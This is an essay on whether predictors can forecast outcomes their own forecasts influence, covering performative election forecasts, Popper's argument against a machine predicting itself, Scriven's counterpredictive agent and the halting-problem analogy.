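# Can a predictor predict its own output? Popper, MacKay and the 1950s dispute over election forecasts

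## When a forecast is part of what it forecasts

Prediction faces a special difficulty when the forecast or the forecaster is part of what is being predicted. Computing an eclipse does not affect the moon, but an economist who announces a recession may frighten firms into cutting investment and so contribute to the recession. Between 1950 and the mid-1960s, philosophers, economists and social scientists argued over how deep this difficulty goes. Some thought it limited what any predictor could know, even in a deterministic world. Others thought a careful forecaster could adjust the figures to allow for it.

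Suppose a pollster with good data and a sound method privately expects a candidate to win 48% of the vote and must decide what figure to print. Suppose also that voters sympathise with whoever is behind, so the candidate gains one percentage point for every point the printed figure falls below 50 and loses one for every point it exceeds 50. If she prints 48, he gains two points and ends on 50, so her printed forecast is wrong even though her method was exact. If she foresees this and prints 50 instead, nobody has a reason to switch and he ends on 48. If she kept correcting each figure to the result it would produce, she would alternate between 48 and 50 forever. But if she prints 49, he gains one point and gets 49, as forecast.

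### Two separate questions

In the pollster's town, a forecast can still come true after people hear it, but it has to be a different figure from the one she privately believes. The economists in the dispute mostly cared about whether such a figure always exists and whether a forecaster could find it.

The philosophers mostly cared about whether a predictor can know its own output before producing it. Suppose a computer does the pollster's work, and on Friday someone asks it which figure it will put out on Monday. It could run Monday's calculation at once, but then it would just be producing the output three days early, without having known it beforehand. There may be a shortcut, but the issue is whether one must exist for every question and every machine that is powerful and well informed enough.

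Accurate public forecasting may be possible even where self-prediction is not, so a method for it does not show that a machine can predict itself. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, distinguishes predicting another agent from predicting oneself, but argues that the first becomes the second once a prediction reaches the agent. The agent's behaviour then depends on the predictor's, so the two form one system and the predictor has to forecast itself as well. That seems right for a predictor that must derive everything, including its own announcement, from the state of the world. A pollster, however, needs to know only how the voters would respond to each figure she might print, and she can know that without knowing which figure she will print. She can then choose one that will be accurate once published. The computer's difficulty on Friday, by contrast, does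 not depend on anyone reading its output.

### Private and public predictions

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani supplied much of the vocabulary for the pollster's problem. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), their paper *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) distinguished private from public predictions. A *private prediction* is a forecast that the people whose behaviour it concerns never learn of, such as the 48 in the pollster's desk drawer. A *public prediction* is a forecast announced to those people, such as the 48 on the front page.

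Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that private predictions have no causal powers. This is true only if nobody acts on the prediction, as when it stays in a drawer. A forecast that voters never see may still affect an election if the candidate's campaign manager sees it and spends money because of it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of a forecast of someone's future heart disease, which can change the treatment and therefore the chance of disease. This can happen even if the patient never hears the forecast.

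The *response function* is the rule that gives the actual outcome for each forecast that might be published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it as

y = R(ŷ),

where ŷ (read "y-hat") is the published forecast and y is what then happens. In the pollster's town, for figures around the halfway mark, R(ŷ) = 98 − ŷ. So R(48) is 50, R(50) is 48, and R(49) is 49. A *self-consistent forecast* is one that comes true when published, which means that ŷ = R(ŷ). Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point* of the function, a number that goes in and comes out unchanged. The pollster's 49 is one.

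Her voters show an *underdog effect*, moving towards the candidate whom the forecast shows losing. In another town, voters might show a *bandwagon effect* and move towards the expected winner. Suppose the candidate there gains half a point for every point the printed forecast is above 50, and loses half a point for every point it is below. The private expectation is still 48, but now R(ŷ) = 48 + ½(ŷ − 50). If the pollster prints 48, he loses a point and gets 47. The forecast that comes true is 46. So a pollster who privately expects 48 should print a higher number in the first town and a lower one in the second. She cannot tell which town she is in from data on how people intend to vote, because she also needs to know how they react to polls.

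### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast that influences its own outcome may move the outcome towards what it predicts or away from it. The sociologist Robert Merton made the first case famous as the self-fulfilling prophecy. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes his definition, in which the prophecy begins with "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", and the new behaviour then makes the false belief true. A forecast of tomorrow's sunrise comes true but is not self-fulfilling, because it was not false to begin with. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail is self-fulfilling if enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money. A *self-defeating* forecast prevents what it predicts.

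Both kinds occur in ordinary software. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give two examples. A video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends largely on whether people want to do what others do. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do and "hermits" if they do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, since nobody wants to be last in the queue, while drivers choosing a road are hermits. A forecast of what most people will do tends to fulfil itself among trackers and defeat itself among hermits.

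The tendency is a property of the audience, but whether a forecast comes true also depends on the figure. In the first town, a published forecast of 48 is self-defeating, but a published forecast of 49 shown to the same voters meets Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it would have been false if unpublished and publication made it true.

This was a problem for anyone who hoped to model social science on physics, where people trust a theory when its predictions succeed. Palacio-Vera points out that a false prediction may pass its test because people acted on it, and a correct one may fail for the same reason. The pollster who forecasts 48 and sees 50 looks incompetent, although her model of the town was accurate until the newspaper published her forecast.

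### Laplace's intelligence

A much older idea of perfect prediction lies behind the philosophers' half of the dispute. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 in English), which grew out of a 1795 lecture, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated the present state of the universe as the effect of its earlier state and the cause of the next. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that was vast enough to analyse these data. One formula would then cover the largest bodies and the lightest atom, and for this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace included human choices, writing that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it. The intelligence would therefore foresee the decisions of pollsters and voters as well as the movements of the planets.

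Laplace's evidence came from astronomy. The English astronomer Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as the same comet and announced that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut then worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. It did so in March, which was close enough for Laplace to count the forecast as verified. He thought that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes it look otherwise. He also thought that the human mind, however far it advanced, would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described.

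Philosophers now call a system *deterministic* if its present state and its laws fix all its later states. For example, two identical perfect clocks set to the same time will always agree. A *predictor* is a machine or person that computes statements about future events from laws and data, as Clairaut did. Determinism is a claim about the world, whereas predictability is a claim about what some predictor could work out. Laplace's picture makes it easy to miss the step from determinism to predictability.

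Whether the step is safe depends on whether the predictor is part of the world it predicts. Laplace did not say where his intelligence was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, he probably had God in mind. On that reading it is an *external predictor*, an imagined predictor outside the world whose predictions have no effect in it. Clairaut and the pollster are *embedded predictors*, physical parts of the world they predict. This hardly matters for Clairaut, whose written prediction has a negligible effect on the comet, but it matters a great deal for the pollster, whose published forecast can change how people vote.

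Suppose that the pollster's town is deterministic, so that its state on Sunday fixes both the forecast she prints in Monday's newspaper, say 48, and the result of Tuesday's vote, say 50. An external predictor who knows Sunday's state and the laws can work out both numbers and correctly forecast 50, because writing down that forecast is not an event in the town and does not affect the vote. The pollster's own forecast is the figure in the newspaper, which Sunday's state has already fixed. She is right only if that figure happens to match the vote, and determinism guarantees that each has a definite value but not that the two agree. Giving her the external predictor's answer would not help. The vote is 50 when the newspaper prints 48, but it would be 48 if she printed 50.

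An embedded predictor also faces a problem that Clairaut could ignore, because its own calculations are part of the world it forecasts. A complete forecast would have to include what the predictor is about to compute, which is the computer's Friday problem again. Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued that no machine could fully predict its own future calculations.

Popper's conclusion depends on what determinism means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined it in terms of predictability in *The Open Universe* (1982), and Takács reports that the predictor he had in mind was a physical one inside the system it was to predict. Showing that no such predictor can foresee everything refutes determinism on Popper's definition, but on the earlier one it shows only that a world's future can be fixed without any of its inhabitants being able to calculate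 it. Takács takes Popper's argument to imply that the universe itself is indeterministic, but acknowledges that most authors draw the weaker conclusion. The weaker conclusion looks right, since the external predictor succeeds in the pollster's town without there being any gap in the chain of causes.

### From Morgenstern to Scriven

The dispute had two sources, one in economics and one in logic. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would disturb the economy it described. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided, and in 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Merton published his essay on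 the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, and in 1950 Popper applied Gödel's result to predicting machines in a two-part article on indeterminism in physics. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, proved that under certain conditions a public prediction can come true despite its own influence. Accounts differ on whom they were answering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner read the 1954 papers as answers to Morgenstern, and Palacio-Vera treats them as replies to the literature that Merton set off. But Perdomo points out that Simon said he had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek, which should settle the question at least for Simon. Later arguments turned to individual decisions. In 1960 Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the brain, argued that even a person whose brain ran like clockwork could not be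 bound to accept a forecast of his own decision. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described an agent who works out what a predictor will say about him and then does the opposite.

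## Popper's self-predicting machine

Popper set out his argument in 1950 in a two-part article, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*. He expanded it in *The Open Universe*, which he wrote in the 1950s but did not publish until 1982. Popper thought that some events would be unpredictable even if Newton had been right about everything. Most physicists believed, as many still do, that Newton's physics made the future certain and that chance entered physics only with quantum theory. Popper's test case was a calculating machine that obeys Newton's laws and is given the task of predicting its own behavior.

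### Scientific determinism

Popper called the view he attacked "scientific" determinism. According to Baczyński's Polish study of the argument, *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera* (1999), Popper read Laplace's intelligence as a superhuman scientist, not God, because its foresight came entirely from science. But nobody can test a claim about a scientist who may need infinitely many data and infinitely exact measurements. So Popper replaced the intelligence with a physical predictor that obeys the same laws as everything around it and measures with only finite accuracy.

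The predictor must forecast some event, such as the speed of a particle, at a chosen time and to a chosen precision, in a system that outside influences do not disturb enough to matter. In 1950 Popper took determinism to be the thesis that someone could build a predictor for every such task. In *The Open Universe* he took it to require instead that one could predict the future state of any closed physical system from within that system, to any chosen precision. His argument works much better against the later version.

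Popper insisted on prediction "from within" because physicists had already used that standard against determinism in quantum theory, and he was applying it to Newton's physics. Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had argued that nobody can measure both the position and the speed of a particle exactly, because measuring one disturbs the other. In a passage that Takács quotes, Popper points out that this counts against determinism only if determinism entails predictability from within, since an external predictor would disturb nothing.

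### How accurate must the measurements be?

He added a condition that he called the *principle of accountability*. Someone who wants a forecast of a certain accuracy must be able to calculate beforehand how accurately she has to measure the present. Suppose a billiard player wants to forecast a ball's position to within a millimetre, and every collision doubles any error in her measurement of its starting position. To forecast six collisions ahead, she must measure the starting position to within a sixty-fourth of a millimetre. For sixty collisions, she must measure it to within much less than the width of an atomic nucleus. That is impossible in practice, but she can calculate the accuracy she needs, so the game satisfies the principle.

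Without the principle, a determinist whose forecast fails can always reply that the measurements were not good enough, so no experiment could ever count against his view. The physicist Mendel Sachs objected that human limitations prevent physics from ever satisfying the principle. Baczyński thinks this objection is harmless, since Popper's purpose was to make determinism testable. The objection still has some force, because if no theory could satisfy the principle, refuting a version of determinism that includes it is no great achievement.

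Popper believed that Newton's physics fails to meet this requirement. His evidence was a theorem of the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who in 1898 studied a point sliding without friction over an endless curved surface. Some paths stay in a bounded region forever, but arbitrarily close to the start of each of these, another path begins that runs off to infinity. However precisely someone measures the start of a bounded path, they cannot tell whether the point will ever run off. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed Popper's book in the London Review of Books, agreed with him about Newton's physics, because a vanishingly small difference at the start can become indefinitely large.

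Hadamard's theorem rules out forecasts with no time limit, but a predictor can still say where a moving body will be in an hour if her measurement is good enough. Determinism as Popper defines it requires forecasts for a chosen time. In *Popper on Determinism*, Clark (1995) credits Popper with seeing the importance of the instability behind the theorem long before chaos theory became fashionable, but calls it an open and difficult question how far instability can imitate real indeterminism.

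The argument about self-prediction does not depend on any of this. Popper assumes the machine has the right laws and calculates perfectly, and claims that it will still fail to predict some of its own states.

### Can a machine describe itself?

To illustrate the difficulty, Popper imagined a man drawing a plan of the room he is sitting in. The plan is in the room, so it has to show itself, but it never shows the stroke he is making at that moment. The example would fail as a proof, and Popper put it in an afterword to *The Open Universe*, not in the sections that contain his proof.

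Suppose the room is five metres wide and the plan is one-fiftieth of its size. The plan is then ten centimetres wide, its image on the plan is two millimetres wide, and the image within that image is 0.04 millimetres wide, which is thinner than a pencil line. Popper's determinist promises only finite precision, and at any such precision the nest of plans stops after a few layers. The man can also deal with his moving hand by drawing it resting on the corner of the table, then putting down the pencil and resting his hand there. The plan is then right, though it was wrong while he was drawing it.

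A computer program can describe itself exactly, without any rounding. The trick works in English too. Consider this instruction:

Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys it produces a copy of the whole instruction. There is no infinite regress, because the phrase inside the quotation marks is text to copy, while the same phrase outside them is an order to carry out. Programmers have written self-reproducing programs this way in many languages. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result, now known as the *recursion theorem*. For any task that a program can perform on the text of a program, such as counting its letters or running it, there is a program that performs that task on its own text.

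A machine can therefore hold a complete description of its own design and starting state. In a deterministic world, that description, the laws of nature and any outside input together determine everything the machine will do. Maynard Smith rejected Laplace's intelligence on the grounds that no calculator smaller than the universe could contain the necessary information. That may well be true of the universe in full detail, but a machine has room for its own description, so if it cannot predict what it will do, there must be another reason.

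### A machine that knows and a machine that has to wait

Suppose that a machine has its own blueprint and uses it to simulate itself step by step. It needs, say, 100 steps to set up the simulation, and then at least one real step for each step it simulates. The simulation therefore always stays at least 100 steps behind the machine. To predict its own output, the machine needs a way to reach the result in fewer steps than the original calculation takes.

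Some machines can predict their own output. If a machine prints 0 every minute, whatever anyone asks it, then it answers correctly when asked what it will print at any later time. It does not even need a description of itself. This may not count as prediction, since the machine ignores the question. But the controller of a traffic light that repeats the same pattern every 90 seconds can calculate what colour the light will be a billion seconds from now, which is more than thirty years. Dividing a billion by 90 leaves a remainder of 10, so the light will be the same colour then as it will be ten seconds from now.

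Some machines, then, can predict their own output. Popper claimed that no predictor can predict *all* its own future states, and by a predictor he meant a machine able to take on any physical forecasting task. The machine that prints 0 is not a predictor in this sense, because it gets most questions about eclipses wrong.

Suppose a machine starts with the number 3 and squares it repeatedly, each time dividing by a certain 600-digit number and keeping only the remainder. After a million rounds it prints 0 if the result is even and 1 if it is odd. At a thousand rounds a second, this takes just under 17 minutes. Cryptographers have proposed calculations of this kind for locking a message for a fixed time, because nobody knows how to skip the intermediate rounds without knowing the prime factors of the 600-digit number. If someone asks the machine at the start what it will print, and it doesn't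 have those factors, it has no known way to answer faster than doing the calculation, so its prediction would come no earlier than the output.

Others can predict the machine's output. A copy that runs ten times as fast finishes in 100 seconds, a copy started yesterday has already finished, and a person who knows the prime factors can find the answer almost at once. The machine itself could store the digit and print it a week later. It would then have a correct forecast of its own printout for days, but only after doing the computation.

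The claim that there is no shortcut makes sense only for a general method that has to handle many different inputs, because a program can always have any single answer written into it. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved this general claim in 1965. They showed that however many steps one allows, there are problems that a machine can solve in that number of steps but that no method can solve, for all inputs, in substantially fewer. So a predictor that accepts every kind of calculation will meet some whose results it cannot give early. This is less striking than a machine that cannot describe itself, but it is enough for Popper's conclusion that no general predictor foresees all its own states in time.

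### Information and Gödel's sentence

Telling the machine about itself might help it, but Popper thought, as Takács reports, that such information could disturb the system that receives it. Suppose a machine has a counter that stands at 4 and goes up by one whenever the machine reads a message. The message "your counter stands at 4" becomes false when the machine reads it. The message "your counter stands at 5" becomes true because, like the pollster's 49, it already allows for its own effect. Disturbance rules out a correct message only when every possible message would make itself false, as with a machine wired to do the opposite of whatever it reads.

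Popper's other obstacle was logical. According to Takács, he derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's theorem about undecided statements, so his argument needs that theorem to apply to physical predictors. The reasoning carries over fairly easily to a machine, A, that prints sentences and never prints a false one. A cannot print the sentence "Machine A will never print this sentence," because printing it would make it false. The sentence is therefore true, so there is a true statement about A's future that A cannot print, no matter how long it runs or how much hardware it has.

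A faster machine does not escape this limit, but the limit applies only to A. Machine B can truthfully print the sentence about A, and so can we. A determinist might not mind that a predictor cannot announce its own silence on one contrived sentence, provided that it predicts eclipses and elections correctly. The computer scientist John Case, in *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality*, discusses similar proofs about the limits of what machines can infer, and asks whether the world contains any self-referential cases that are not artificial. Turing's result about whether programs stop is less contrived, but it too concerns programs that may run forever, not forecasts for a particular date.

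### From the machine to its surroundings

The argument so far concerns only what a machine can work out about itself, but scientific determinism is a thesis about every event in the world. In Baczyński's account, Popper next argues that a predictor acts on its surroundings. If it cannot foresee its own states, it cannot foresee their effects either, so it cannot foresee some events around it. It can predict the world from within only at a precision coarse enough that its own influence does not matter.

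How much this argument weakens determinism depends on the precision the determinist claims. It does little damage if he claims only the accuracy Clairaut needed to predict the return of Halley's comet. But Popper's opponent claimed that predictions could reach *any* degree of accuracy, and at a fine enough scale, whether the machine prints a 0 or a 1 affects the air in the room.

Popper's 1950 definition requires that, for every task, someone could construct a predictor that carries it out. His proof shows that every predictor fails at some task, namely predicting some part of its own future. Both can be true because another predictor can do the task that the first one fails. Machine A cannot predict what it will print, but a copy of A started a day earlier can. Popper himself described prediction this way in a 1950 passage that Takács quotes, where a predictor reproduces an event "in another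 system" by reproducing a state that preceded it.

The later definition avoids this problem by requiring a forecast of the whole closed system from within it, and that system includes the early copy of A. The copy would have to predict itself as well as A, and adding a third machine to predict the copy would leave the third machine unpredicted. No machine inside the system can produce the complete forecast in time. But this does not show that there is any particular event, such as A's printout on Monday, that no machine could have predicted.

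The physicist David Wolpert later reached a similar result without assuming Newton's laws. As Scientific American reported, he proved that whatever laws govern a universe, there are facts about it that its inhabitants cannot learn by experiment or predict by computation.

### Tomorrow's knowledge

Popper made a parallel argument about people. If we could know now what science will have discovered a thousand years from now, we would already have discovered it, so it would not be a future discovery. A scientist who cannot foresee what she will know tomorrow also cannot foresee how she will act on that knowledge, so she cannot predict the parts of the world that depend on her actions.

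He used this in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* to argue against *historicism*, his name for the belief that we can predict the course of human history. He argued that we cannot predict it because the growth of knowledge influences history, and we cannot predict that growth by rational methods. The online magazine Mises Wire calls the claim about predicting knowledge the key step.

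That claim is true if it means that nobody can state a discovery in full before making it. But we can still predict some things about future knowledge. In the 1740s an astronomer could confidently predict that people would know by 1760 whether Halley's comet had returned, without being able to say whether it would. A teacher can predict in September which theorems her pupils will know by June because she already knows the theorems. The difficulty arises only when nobody yet has the knowledge being predicted.

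According to Baczyński, Popper used "growth" to mean the acceptance of theories that we do not yet accept or have never heard of, not merely the appearance of new ideas. His argument is weaker for theories that we have heard of. A sociologist who notices that all the young physicists favour a theory and all its opponents are about to retire can predict that physicists will accept it within twenty years, without having any opinion on whether it is true. Popper could reply that she has predicted a change of fashion and not a growth of knowledge, but a change of fashion among physicists may affect history just as much.

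The last step, from knowledge to history, also needs qualifying, because much of what happens next year does not depend on what anyone discovers before then. Popper accepted this. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes him as writing that his argument is compatible with testing social theories, including economic ones. The argument affects the pollster's forecast very little, because nobody is likely to make a discovery before Tuesday that changes how the town votes. Clark thinks the philosopher Peter Urbach effectively criticised Popper's arguments against historicism in a 1978 paper.

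### Does any of this make the world indeterministic?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie objected that even if nobody can calculate an event in time, we may be able to see afterwards that a full enough description of the earlier state entailed it. For example, someone with only the million-round machine could not know the digit until almost 17 minutes had passed, but the starting number and the rule had fixed it from the beginning.

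Rummens and Cuypers (2009) argue in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* that determinism implies that an external predictor could in principle succeed, but not that an embedded one could. According to Baczyński, the philosopher Anthony O'Hear objected that Popper's argument concerns only knowledge about one's own knowledge, and asked whether every determinist must believe that someone could construct a predictor for every task, though there is no obvious reason to believe this.

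Clark cites a definition of determinism by the logician Richard Montague that does not refer to predictors, although he adds that it has formal difficulties. Roughly, a theory is deterministic if any two histories that obey it and agree at one moment also agree at all later moments. Clark also cites the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who found cases in classical physics where the laws and a computable starting state fix a later state that no computer can calculate to arbitrary precision. These cases help Popper, since scientific determinism then fails even when no machine has to predict itself. They also strengthen the objection, since the later state is determined even though it cannot be computed.

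Popper conceded the point. He said he had set out to refute scientific determinism, not versions that no argument could refute, such as Gallie's. Baczyński worries that this makes Popper's position too safe, because he can answer any criticism by saying he meant some other determinism. The worry is fair, but Popper's argument still matters, because people often believe in determinism on the grounds that science predicts so well, and they assume its predictions could keep improving without limit. If that assumption is false, the success of astronomy is much weaker evidence that everything is fixed.

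Popper also distinguished a deterministic theory from a deterministic world. He compared theories to nets that we make to catch the world, and argued that a net may have features the world lacks. Newton's equations let us calculate later states from earlier ones, but that no more proves that the world is deterministic than the success of descriptions in English proves that the world is English. This leaves open whether the world is deterministic, and Popper did not claim otherwise. He argued separately against metaphysical determinism, the belief that the future is fixed whether or not anyone could predict it.

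Someone arguing for indeterminism today could question whether Newton's physics is deterministic. Del Santo (2020), in *Indeterminism, causality and information*, argues that physicists can interpret classical mechanics as fundamentally indeterministic. The usual reading assumes that each particle's position is exact to infinitely many decimal places at every moment. If only finitely many of those digits have definite values at any moment, then in an unstable system like the billiard game, the present does not fix where the balls will be after enough collisions. The future would then be open because the present is not perfectly definite, whether or not machines could predict their own output.

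## The machine that does the opposite of what is predicted

Popper's machine cannot predict all of its own future, but a copy started a day earlier may still predict it. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven argued that nobody else could predict the choice of a person who wants to frustrate the predictor, however good the predictor's data and however powerful its computers. He began by admitting that people remember such claims of impossibility mainly for the dates on which someone disproved them. A simple box shows the difficulty more clearly than a person does.

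Takács adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Holton. A box has a red lamp and a blue lamp, exactly one of which will light at noon, and a red button and a blue button. At 11:59 a predictor must press the button that matches the lamp it expects to light. But the red button switches on the blue lamp, and the blue button switches on the red one. The predictor knows every law of physics and every detail of the wiring, has unlimited computing power, and is in a deterministic universe. It still can't predict correctly, because whichever button it presses, the lamp of the other color lights.

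The box is a *counterpredictive device*, a system that reads a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) points out that such a device can be built even if determinism is true, since any machine that computes a function with two possible values can serve as one.

### Four ways to respond

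There are only four ways to connect two buttons to two lamps so that each button lights exactly one lamp.

| Response | If the predictor presses red | If the predictor presses blue | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | red lights | red lights | red |
| Always blue | blue lights | blue lights | blue |
| Follow | red lights | blue lights | red and blue |
| Oppose | blue lights | red lights | none |

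An announcement comes true if it is a fixed point of the response function, like the pollster's 49. The boxes that always light the same lamp ignore the buttons, so predicting them is like predicting an eclipse. With the box that follows, the predictor cannot be wrong, but its knowledge of physics gives it no reason to press one button rather than the other. In Ismael's purely verbal example, a computer is asked what answer it is about to display, and whatever it displays is true. Only the box that opposes makes every announcement false.

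Rummens and Cuypers call the follower's mechanism "fatalist" and treat it as an exception. They claim that when an action depends on the forecast of it, there is generally no forecast that comes true. Counting the possible responses does not support this, since three of the four boxes above have a true announcement. With three lamps and three buttons there are 27 possible boxes, and 8 have no true announcement. As the number of lamps grows, the share without one rises towards about 37%. These shares assume that boxes are wired at random, and an audience that dislikes the predictor may oppose its forecasts more often. But telling people a forecast about themselves does not by itself make it fail.

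People can also respond to forecasts differently depending on the circumstances. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that someone might accept most forecasts of his behaviour but defy one if he learns that someone is using it to manipulate him. They call this ability *take-it-or-leave-it control*, and point out that a fully deterministic brain could have it. MacKay's argument raises the further question of what a person ought to believe when he hears a forecast of his own decision.

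### A race between two calculators

According to Rummens and Cuypers, Scriven assumed that the agent has the same information as the predictor and can calculate equally well. The agent works out the prediction without being told and does the opposite. Scriven inferred that the information must imply either a false prediction or no prediction at all.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes replied to Scriven's paper before it was in print, at a meeting in Columbus, Ohio, on 2 May 1963. He published his comments as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964). Rummens and Cuypers cite him in support of their view that the situation remains fully deterministic. The information implies what the agent will do, and Scriven's argument could show at most that this particular predictor will not derive it.

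The outcome also depends on who has time to finish calculating. The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson raised this problem in 1966 in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, where they called the two parties the predictor and the avoider. Suppose that each tries to simulate the other's reasoning to the end, and needs at least one more step than the other to do so. If the avoider stops after 1,000 steps, a predictor with 1,001 steps can finish the simulation and predict his choice correctly. But an avoider with 1,002 steps can simulate that predictor and do the opposite. Either of them can have enough time, given how much the other has, but they cannot both have enough. Scriven had tacitly assumed that they could, so Lewis and Richardson read his argument as a refutation of that assumption. That seems right, because it is inconsistent to allow both sides unlimited calculation in this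 contest.

The mathematician I. J. Good also treated the problem as one of speed, in a 1971 paper on free will and computation. Rummens and Cuypers reply that speed does not help against a device that receives the forecast. If both sides calculate at finite speeds, one can always choose a faster device. If both are infinitely fast, the forecast flips between red and blue without settling. An infinitely fast predictor can beat a slower device, but only by waiting until the device has no time left to react. Suppose the switch in the box takes a thousandth of a second to work. A predictor that presses a button a millionth of a second before noon may be right, but its forecast is hardly useful, which is why the predictor has to press at 11:59. Speed therefore decides Scriven's original contest, in which the avoider has to work out the forecast for himself, but does not matter for the box, which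 gets the forecast through a wire.

### Turing's contrary program

Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop uses an opponent of the same kind. It goes like this:

1. Suppose somebody has written a program called Oracle. Given the text of any program and an input for it, Oracle always answers correctly, after some finite time, either "stops" or "runs forever".
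2. Write a second program called Contrary, which contains a copy of Oracle. When Contrary receives the text of a program, it uses Oracle to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If the answer is "stops", Contrary goes round in an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
3. Now give Contrary its own text. Oracle has to answer whether Contrary will stop on this very input.
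4. If Oracle answers "stops", Contrary runs forever. If it answers "runs forever", Contrary stops. Both answers are false, so nobody can write Oracle.

Dorst notes in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that this argument has the same structure as the counterpredictive device. "Stops" and "runs forever" replace the two lamps, and Contrary does the opposite of what Oracle predicts. But nobody has to press a button, because Contrary works out the prediction itself, as Scriven's avoider does. Contrary also has no deadline, so it doesn't matter how long Oracle takes.

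The proof is a poor fit for the box because it has no deadline, whereas the question about the lamps concerns noon. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the proof is entirely irrelevant. Anyone can find out what a program will be doing after a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps, but it may be impossible to find out whether it will *ever* do a certain thing. He imagines simulating an immortal man to see whether the man will ever say "abibliophobia". If the man has not said it after a thousand simulated years, he might still say it in the next year.

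Syrakos is right that Turing's theorem alone implies nothing about noon, but the same argument works with a deadline. Suppose somebody claims to have a faster Oracle that can determine in only 900,000 steps whether any program will stop within a million. Contrary can run this Oracle on itself and still have almost 100,000 steps left. If the Oracle predicts that Contrary will stop in time, Contrary idles past the millionth step. Otherwise, it stops at once. The fast Oracle is therefore wrong about Contrary, though anyone can still get the right answer by running Contrary for the full million steps. Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem about shortcuts rests on this kind of argument.

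In 2012 the physicist Seth Lloyd used limits of this kind to explain why people feel free. As Ismael recounts his argument, no general technique can tell you whether you will ever reach a decision, and you generally cannot find out what you will decide with less work than simulating your deliberation. Ismael objects that a faster method would not help, since you could look at its result and then do the opposite. She is right about people who are inclined to defy a forecast. But Lloyd's argument also covers people who would go along with the forecast and cannot get it in time.

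### Knowing the answer and being unable to announce it

Suppose the predictor facing the box is set to press red if its calculations don't settle on an answer. Then the blue lamp will light at noon, and Rummens and Cuypers point out that everyone can know this, including the predictor. The predictor cannot press the button for the right answer, even though it has computed that answer.

Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between an embedded predictor and an external one by counting equations. The starting state of the universe and its laws determine which button the predictor presses, P, and which lamp lights, A. That gives two equations for two unknowns. An external predictor must make its own forecast, P*, equal to A. This adds a third equation but also a third unknown, so there is always a solution. An embedded predictor must make P equal to A, which adds a third equation but no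 new unknown. All three equations can still hold, for example when the predictor presses red on the box that always lights red, but they never hold for the box that does the opposite of what is predicted.

Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that a correct forecast stored in the embedded predictor's memory is already physical, so the forecast's being physical is not the whole problem. The predictor is "stuck with this prediction" because it cannot reveal the forecast without making it false. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, the private prediction is correct, but no public prediction can be.

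A good test is whether the predictor could write the correct answer in a private notebook. With the box it can, as long as it is able to press one colour while writing down the other, so it can compute the answer but cannot announce it truthfully. The notebook does not help Oracle against Contrary, which can work out what Oracle would write there without reading it, so in that case Oracle cannot compute the correct answer.

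The distinction disappears if the predictor has to press whatever it computes. Syrakos describes a computer that simulates the whole room, itself included, and must act on the result. To find out what will happen at noon, it needs to know which button it will press at 11:59, but that depends on what it predicts for noon. If it guesses red, it calculates that blue will light, and if it changes its guess to blue, it calculates that red will light, so it never settles on an answer. This predictor cannot write the answer in a notebook either, but only because its designer has made writing and pressing the same act.

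### Would an outside predictor fail too?

Takács reads Rummens and Cuypers as saying that the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the universe, the predictor reveals its prediction, and the system it predicts is counterpredictive. The philosopher Victor Gijsbers rejects the first two conditions. According to Takács, Gijsbers argues that an external predictor must also calculate its forecasts by some method. If a device inside the universe can carry out the same method, it can work out the outsider's forecast and do the opposite, even though nobody has revealed the forecast. Gijsbers therefore traces the paradox to Turing's theorem and concludes that perfect knowledge of a deterministic system and its laws does not guarantee that the system is completely predictable.

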